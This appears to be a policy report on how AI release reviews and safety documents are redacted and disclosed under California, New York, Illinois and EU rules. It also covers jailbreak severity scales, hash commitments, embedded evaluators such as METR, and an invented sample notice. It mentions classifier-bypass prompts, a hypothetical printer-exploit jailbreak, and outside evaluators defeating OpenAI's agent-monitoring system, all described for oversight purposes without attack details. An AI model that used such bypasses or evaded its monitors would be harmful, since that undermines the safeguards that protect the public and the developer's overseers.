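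The Code's transparency chapter covers a different set of technical documents, which the provider keeps for the AI Office and for companies that build on its model. Publishing them is recommended but optional, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### The four regimes compared

| | Who can see the full text | What the public sees | Who can challenge a redaction | Maximum penalty |
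|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Nobody outside the company by right | Framework and release report, with redactions explained | The attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Nobody outside the company by right, unless new rules change this | The same two documents, with redactions explained | The attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
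| Illinois, SB 315 (audits from 2028) | The auditor | The same two documents, plus a summary and a redacted copy of the audit | The auditor, by reporting it; the attorney general, by suing | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| European Union, AI Act and Code | The AI Office, except for what national security laws protect | A summary, where necessary for dealing with systemic risk | The AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

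The American fines are small for these companies. A large frontier developer has revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A company might accept such a fine to hide something, although several violations would cost more and a lawsuit would bring bad publicity. In Europe, a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million for breaching the AI Act, though not for breaching the Code itself, which is voluntary.

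These rules are too new for anyone to have much experience with them. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. Of the three state laws, only California's was in force that year.

### One redaction under each regime

Suppose a large developer tests a classifier with 300 prompts designed to bypass it, and three get through. The classifier scores the danger of each request from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.7. In its system card, the developer reports that the classifier blocked 99% of the prompts, but it redacts the prompts and the 0.7 threshold.

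Public safety is a good reason to redact the three prompts that worked, at least until the developer has blocked them. It is a weaker reason to redact the other 297, though some of those may work on another company's model.

Redacting the classifier's threshold is harder to justify. An attacker who can't see the score of their own request learns almost nothing useful from the threshold, and a rival with a different classifier can't do much with it either. The developer would have a better case for redacting the number of blocked requests that leads to a ban.

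In California, the developer must explain both redactions. For the prompts, it could write that it removed 300 of them because some still get past its safeguards. For the threshold, it would need a reason that might convince a court the redaction was necessary. It must keep the unredacted prompts and threshold for five years. The attorney general could sue over the threshold, but the statute doesn't specify whether two bad redactions in one document count as one violation or two. The developer could have avoided the problem by publishing the 99% figure and leaving out the rest. The thresholds that SB 53 requires it to describe are those for deciding whether a model is dangerous, not the one at which a classifier blocks a request.

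The result in New York would be much the same from January 2027, unless the new office makes stricter rules. Under the 2025 version of the law, the developer would have had to keep all 300 prompts even if it had never mentioned them.

From 2028, the auditor in Illinois could read the prompts and the threshold, perhaps at the developer's offices. If the auditor decided that redacting the threshold wasn't necessary and treated this as a material deviation, the audit report would have to explain why. The developer could try to redact the threshold again in the published report, but would struggle to find a legal ground for redacting the criticism.

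The European AI Office would receive the Model Report unredacted, but not necessarily all 300 prompts. If the developer sent only the minimum of five random samples, the Office would have about a 5% chance of seeing any of the three successful prompts. It would need about 190 samples for a 95% chance. The Code partly solves this problem by also requiring the developer to supply any records of the model's behaviour that materially help explain a systemic risk, which would often include a successful bypass.

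The Code doesn't specifically require the developer to disclose the classifier's threshold. But the developer must describe the safeguard and its limitations, which would be hard to do well without indicating how cautiously the threshold is set.

The developer could leave the prompts and the threshold out of the summary for the European public without explanation. But companies tend to publish one system card for the whole world, so European readers would probably benefit from the explanation that California requires.

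### A government's own test results

These four regimes regulate developers, and none requires a government to publish the results of its own tests. The closest provision in the state laws requires a large developer to summarise how far "third-party evaluators" took part in its assessments. None of the three state laws defines that term. If it includes CAISI, a developer would have to disclose that CAISI had tested its model, but not what CAISI found, unless the developer had made those findings part of its own risk assessment.

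A federal contract may override even this duty. SB 53 doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. CAISI tests models under agreements with developers. If such an agreement is a contract that forbids the company to discuss the tests, the company could argue that SB 53 doesn't require it to mention them. The New York act has no such clause, but it does let developers redact information to comply with federal law.

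The states will publish some safety information themselves. California must produce a yearly report on critical safety incidents from 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029, with incident information anonymized and aggregated. New York and Illinois can add anything else they consider relevant to the safety of frontier models. That could include test results, if a state had any and they revealed no trade secrets or security risks.

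In Europe, a developer must send the AI Office any available reports from independent outside evaluators, attached to its Model Report, as far as confidentiality allows. The evaluators still decide whether to publish their findings. The safety chapter doesn't require the Office to publish anything it learns from its own tests.

President Trump's June order lets officials decide whether to share assessments, so a member of the public who wants CAISI's results on GPT-5.6 Sol would have to request them under the Freedom of Information Act. Officials could then claim the same kinds of exemption they have claimed for the framework.

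## What can be published in place of the withheld material?

An agency can explain a release review without publishing a working jailbreak. It could describe its tests in detail, rate the faults it found, publish prompts once they are obsolete, or let outsiders read the whole file and report on it. Each gives readers some evidence, but they must still take something on trust.

### Describing a test without its questions

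McCaslin and colleagues wrote the STREAM standard in 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups. A developer that follows it explains which threat a test relates to, how the testers built and marked it, how they prompted and equipped the model, how the model scored, how that score compares with those of people or other models, and what the developer concluded. Anyone can grade the report, giving one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies.

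Few of the criteria require information an attacker could use. A report earns credit for stating the number of questions, the exact model version, which safeguards were on, and how closely human markers agreed with each other.

Two criteria would be especially useful in a release review. Under the first, the developer states what score would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether it chose that score before running the test. A developer that chooses the score afterwards can always pick one that supports the conclusion it wants. In the standard's hypothetical example, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert laboratory skills.

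Under the second criterion, the developer describes any notable disagreement about what the results mean. To meet it, a Commerce report on Fable 5 would have had to reconcile the department's export restrictions on the model with the praise for its safeguards that Anthropic attributes to CAISI.

The standard also calls for at least one example question with an answer, but the developer can redact most of it. In their sample, McCaslin and colleagues black out the pathogen, the genes and about 600 words of laboratory steps, but leave in the four things an answer must cover and a note that the question is slightly harder than average. A reader can still see that the test requires a complete written protocol, which is much harder than picking the right option from a list.

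Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that benchmarks are the only biological tests whose results outsiders can interpret clearly, because they usually come with example questions. By its count, benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biorisk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Whoever wrote the benchmark usually supplies the examples. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* found developers' reports with no example questions, but those reports date from spring 2025, before the STREAM standard existed, so they don't show that developers ignored it.

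If a detail is too dangerous to publish even in a redacted example, the developer can give it to an independent body such as UK AISI, which then adds a statement to the report. The developer loses no points for this.

STREAM measures only the quality of reporting. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report could meet the standard even if its tests were badly flawed, as long as readers had enough information to notice. The first version also covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, while the American reviews have mostly concerned hacking. The researchers think the standard would be fairly easy to extend.

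Governments have published at this level of detail before. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) released a technical report on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet four weeks after the model came out. One appendix contains the American testers' instructions to the AI model that graded their safeguard tests. These instructions show what the testers counted as a failure, and they can be published without the test prompts.

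### Rating a jailbreak

A severity scale summarises a single fault. In the proposal that Anthropic published on 30 June 2026 and is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, a rater scores a jailbreak on four criteria. Two concern what the attacker gains, and two concern how soon the jailbreak could become a real problem. Suppose a tester finds a prompt that gets a model to write working exploits for one brand of office printer:

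| Criterion | What it measures | Invented finding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools | The jailbroken model exploits nine of ten flaws; weaker public models manage two | High |
| Breadth | How many distinct attack tasks it works for | One brand of printer | Low |
| Ease of weaponization | How little human effort an attack takes | Works about once in 40 tries, and the code then needs a day of editing | Low |
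| Discoverability | How easily someone could obtain the technique | One researcher knows it and reported it privately | Low |

An agency could publish everything in this table except the brand of printer. Readers would learn that the jailbreak gives real new ability against a narrow target and that few people know about it. They would have to trust that the tester had tried other targets, because a low breadth score could also mean that nobody had tested any others.

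If Anthropic and officials had each published scores in June, with a sentence of explanation, outsiders could at least have seen where they disagreed. Anthropic argued that Amazon's finding gave attackers nothing new, which amounts to a low score for capability gain. Officials who worried about harder targets would have given it a higher score.

The June post describes high and low scores but doesn't explain how to combine the four scores. Adding them up would be a mistake, because a well-known, easy and broad jailbreak is harmless if it gives people only what they can already get elsewhere. Anthropic's fuller draft seems to allow for this, judging by its Log4Shell example.

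A developer that rates its own product's faults has a reason to score them low. The scale would be more convincing if a second party, such as CAISI or the person who reported the jailbreak, also scored the faults independently and the developer published both sets of scores.

### Publishing prompts later

A tester can set a date or an event after which each kind of withheld material becomes public. Harmless questions could be published when the tester retires the test. A jailbreak could be published once the developer has fixed it or attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Some biology questions might never be published.

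Delayed release of the prompts provides better evidence than any summary, because outsiders can run them and look for mistakes. But it comes too late to affect the decision. A customer who lost access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks in June would gain little from reading the prompts in 2028. The main benefit is probably that testers are more careful when they know somebody will eventually check their work.

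Readers have to trust that the publisher will keep to the schedule. A promise to publish "when the flaw is fixed" is weak if the developer decides what counts as fixed. A final date would make it stronger, particularly if anyone seeking an extension had to give a public reason.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows the value and the weakness of late disclosure. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed that its classifiers against biological weapons had not covered many contractor conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. By August, attackers could no longer exploit the gap, and readers could reconsider what they had believed about the safeguards during those eleven months. But they learned of the gap about four months after it closed, on a date Anthropic chose.

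### Proving that nobody changed the prompts

A tester who publishes prompts late could secretly improve them first. A cryptographic commitment makes such changes detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Even a tiny change to the file produces a very different fingerprint. For example, the common function SHA-256 turns "hello" into a string that starts with 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that starts with 185f8db3.

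The procedure has four steps:

1. Before getting the model, the tester puts all the prompts and marking rules into one file, *P*, and generates a long random number, *r*, called a salt.
2. The tester computes *C* = SHA-256(*r* ‖ *P*), where ‖ means joining the two together, and publishes *C* in a dated public record.
3. The tester runs the test.
4. Later, the tester gives *r* and *P* to an auditor, who repeats the calculation and checks that the result is *C*.

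To cheat, the tester would need two different files with the same fingerprint. The best general method of finding such a pair takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or around ten billion billion years at a trillion attempts per second.

The salt, a random 256-bit value, protects the prompts. Without it, a developer that had obtained an old copy of the test could hash the copy, compare the result with *C* and learn whether the government was still using that test.

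With a small change, the tester can reveal prompts one at a time. The tester hashes each prompt with its own salt, hashes the results in pairs, repeats the pairing until one hash remains, and publishes that hash. To prove later that a particular prompt was among 300, the tester reveals that prompt, its salt and nine other hashes, without revealing the other 299 prompts. An agency could therefore release its harmless prompts and prove that they belonged to the original set, while keeping the dangerous ones secret.

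A valid commitment proves that the auditor is reading the file that existed on the day of publication. It doesn't prove that the file was any good, because 300 weak prompts also produce a valid hash. It also doesn't prove that the developer hadn't seen the prompts, that the tester ran them all or that the reported scores are right. A dishonest tester could even publish hashes of five prompt sets and later reveal only the one with the most convenient result.

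Some of these gaps are easy to narrow. An agency could allow only one registered hash per review and publish a second hash, covering the transcripts, on the day of its decision. An auditor could then rescore the transcripts and rerun some of the prompts on the same version of the model. Experts would still have to judge whether the prompts were hard enough.

Hashes would also help readers compare results. UK AISI's two different expert-level scores for GPT-5.5 may or may not come from the same tasks. If the tasks were the same, publishing their hashes with each score would have shown this without revealing the tasks.

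### Letting an outsider read the full text

An auditor is also useful for documents that can't be reduced to a score. The best-documented example is METR's series of reviews of the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public would not.

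In its March review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misbehaviour was very low, but thought several of the supporting claims were weak. It said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that a reviewer deciding whether to allow a release doesn't have.

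METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May, was harsher. METR did not think that Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion about models automating research. It published two versions of the review, one of the original report and one that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make, so readers could see its criticisms of the original.

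An outside reader who sees the private version can also catch a public version that sounds more certain. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version also said it was plausible that the overall factor did exceed two, which nobody with only the public text could have known. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

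METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day as that review, shows how little an outside reader can sometimes pass on. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to say so, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's admission that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

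Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. This argument is reasonable for training methods but much weaker for a release review, because a competitor can't train a model faster by learning how many jailbreaks got past a classifier.

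Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to any reliance on private expert judgement. She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, so auditors have no agreed standard to apply, and the field can't develop one if the evidence stays hidden. Her objection is strongest for judgements such as whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It is weaker when an auditor only has to confirm that three of 300 prompts got through, because that doesn't require a mature science.

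METR also has a simple way to tell readers how much its redactions matter. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens by stating that, except where noted, nothing redacted was important to its conclusions. After METR published its report on GPT-5, Sato, a staff member, listed the kinds of material METR had removed, such as longer extracts from the model's reasoning. A government could attach a similar statement to every decision.

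### Who chooses the readers, and what they may publish

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to taking in outside evaluators with access like an employee's, and Altman said that OpenAI would match this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. The arrangements made so far differ a good deal:

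| Outside readers | What they may see | What they may publish | Who chooses and pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Findings without approval, subject to narrow redactions that METR may criticise publicly | Anthropic chose METR, which takes no money from AI companies |
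| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for a narrow review of chemical and biological risks | Only what Anthropic approves | Anthropic chose SecureBio |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Internal code and documents, and some technical staff | A broad summary, with no right to disclose redactions | By agreement with OpenAI |
| Auditors under the White House accord | What each company agrees to show them | What their contracts allow | The company that hires them |

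The terms for METR at Anthropic are the strongest. Six METR employees have desks and company computers, and Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents or its own practices. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the two sides agreed in advance which categories of information could be redacted, and that the team may not share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. Anthropic compares the team to examiners who work inside a large bank, but admits the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or set the terms of their access.

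NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters story, reports that experts worry about this. Anthropic and OpenAI had also sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic became more flexible during the talks. METR can withstand losing a developer's goodwill better than most reviewers because its money comes from donors and public bodies. In August, it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. But it would still lose its access if a developer ended the arrangement.

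Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't depend on it financially, but another of its evaluators, Accenture, is also its business partner. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, the two companies have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together. Accenture is large enough to survive without that deal, but it has an obvious reason to keep Anthropic happy.

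Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps elect the board, could make some of these choices instead of management. The Trust had the power to request an outside review of the August risk report but had not used it when thezvi discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

OpenAI's pilot gave the public less. Over three weeks, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood found several new ways to defeat the system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes. The pilot came before Altman's pledge, so it may not show what OpenAI will agree to now. By mid-October, the company had not presented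 its own plan for embedded evaluators.

The White House accord of 29 September is voluntary. According to Anthropic's summary, signatories pledged to partner with independent external "auditors or evaluators", so a company might count an existing evaluator towards the pledge. Critics cited by Tom's Hardware compare private AI auditors to accountants who depend on the firms they inspect, and some think only government regulation would solve the problem. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and these do come with rules against financial ties.

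All these outsiders read the developers' files. An evaluator at Anthropic might learn what the company told Commerce in June, but not what officials said to each other or why they changed their minds. If the government wants outsiders to confirm its reasoning, it will have to give someone outside access to its own records.

### Amodei's November essay

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five elements for federal legislation: requirements to assess risks, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control of the overall pace of development. He writes that sharing detailed risk analyses with the public improves society's oversight of the industry. In September, he had explained that a developer's own documents aren't enough because, although Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the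 ones choosing what to include and omit", as quoted in Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

The November announcements illustrate his point. Anthropic said it had delayed releasing some new models and training its next one. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, says the release was delayed by six weeks, while Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes the essay as saying the six-week delay was to the start of training, which moved from November to January. Tech Trenches also complains that nobody outside the company saw the original date.

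A stock market filing of 26 October provides some outside evidence for the training delay. In it, Anthropic had already told investors that it had chosen to delay training a new model for more than a month, and a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. The company could also have published a hash of its schedule in the summer and revealed the schedule in November. That would have proved that the earlier date existed, but not that Anthropic had expected to meet it. An embedded evaluator could ask the staff whether they had expected to meet that date.

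### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Scientists and officials had a similar argument over research on H5N1 bird flu. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on altered viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. On 20 December a US biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the main findings without the methods needed to repeat the work. Officials would give the full text to researchers and health authorities who needed it.

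They never found a workable way to do this, because it was hard to decide who qualified and harder to keep the details secret once many people in many countries had them. On 30 March 2012 the board considered revised versions and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's on 21 June, both with their methods. Fouchier had also needed a Dutch export licence to send his paper abroad, an early use of export controls on dangerous knowledge.

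The episode suggests that a promise of "cleared readers only" is meaningless unless someone has already decided who those readers are. It also shows that a board can explain its decision and report a split vote without revealing the dangerous material.

The comparison with flu research fails in several ways. The virologists wanted to publish, whereas the developers and officials in a release review mostly prefer not to. A developer can block a jailbreak, but there is no comparable fix for people's vulnerability to a virus made with a published method. A scientific paper also loses much of its value without its methods, because other scientists can't test it, while a government can leave out the exact prompts and still explain why it stopped a model. The readers who need those prompts are also fewer and easier to identify than the world's flu researchers.

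### The FDA's rejection letters

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers a more encouraging precedent. When it declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a "complete response letter" that explains what is wrong. For decades it generally kept these letters confidential unless it later approved the drug. On 10 July 2025 it published more than 200 of them, after redacting trade secrets and other confidential information. Most were about drugs it had since approved, and some of those were already public. In September it added 89 more, including letters about drugs it hadn't approved, and promised to publish new ones soon after sending them.

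A 2015 *BMJ* article by Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA shows why a regulator should publish its own reasons. It compared 61 letters in which the agency declined to approve a drug, which the FDA did not publish at the time, with the companies' press releases. The press releases covered only 14% of the points the agency had made. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, but only one of the corresponding press releases mentioned this.

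Most of what the public knows about the reviews of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol comes from their developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. The two companies may not have left out anything important, but the drug companies' record is a good reason not to rely on the reviewed company's account.

The FDA had letters to publish, an advantage American AI reviewers lack. It works under a statute, judges drugs by a public standard of safety and effectiveness, and has to tell rejected applicants why it rejected them. An AI release review might end with a phone call instead of a letter. The FDA's letters are also easier to redact because the sensitive material in them is mostly commercial secrets, while a letter about an AI model might describe a flaw that attackers could use immediately. Unlike an approved drug, which stays the same, a model's safeguards may change every week, so a notice about them has to say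 which version it covers.

### A sample notice

The notice below is an invented example about Heron 2, a model whose developer agreed to a voluntary review. Officials asked for a stronger cyber classifier, the developer added one, and the government approved the model for general release on 1 March 2027, after 24 days. Two outside evaluators, whom the notice names, and the congressional committees that oversee the reviewing agency are cleared to read the withheld material. One evaluator adds a signed statement that it read the whole file, that the prompts match the published hash, and that nothing withheld contradicts the stated reasons.

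| Layer | Published now | Published later | Cleared readers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | The framework's text, the definition of a covered model, the 30-day limit and the criteria for clearing a model | The exact cyber threshold, when officials replace it | The current threshold |
| Test prompts | 600 separately written requests from 12 security specialists; two redacted examples; the marking rules; a hash dated 1 February | Harmless prompts when the test retires, and no later than 1 March 2029 | The full set, including prompts based on unpatched flaws |
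| Results | Version 2.3 let 2 of 600 requests through, so the true failure rate is probably below about 1%; the developer's previous model let 31 through; one narrow jailbreak, with its four severity scores | Results for each numbered prompt after six months; the jailbreak once it gives attackers nothing new | Transcripts and the working jailbreak |
| Mitigation plan | The attackers considered, the layers of defence, the limit on accepted risk, the number of known weaknesses (one) and the office that can withdraw the model | Details of the weakness 90 days after the developer fixes it, or a public reason for waiting longer | The unfixed weakness and the triggers for account bans |
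| Decision and reasons | The model was cleared because the new classifier stopped 29 of the 31 requests that had got through before; officials issued no order; the deciding official's name; one reviewer wanted a longer test | The full decision memo after one year, with redactions marked | Intelligence about who might misuse the model |
| Access list | 24 early partners by sector, the criteria for choosing them, how to apply, and the number refused (seven) | Partners' names on the day of general release, unless a partner shows a specific danger | Partners' names during the preview |
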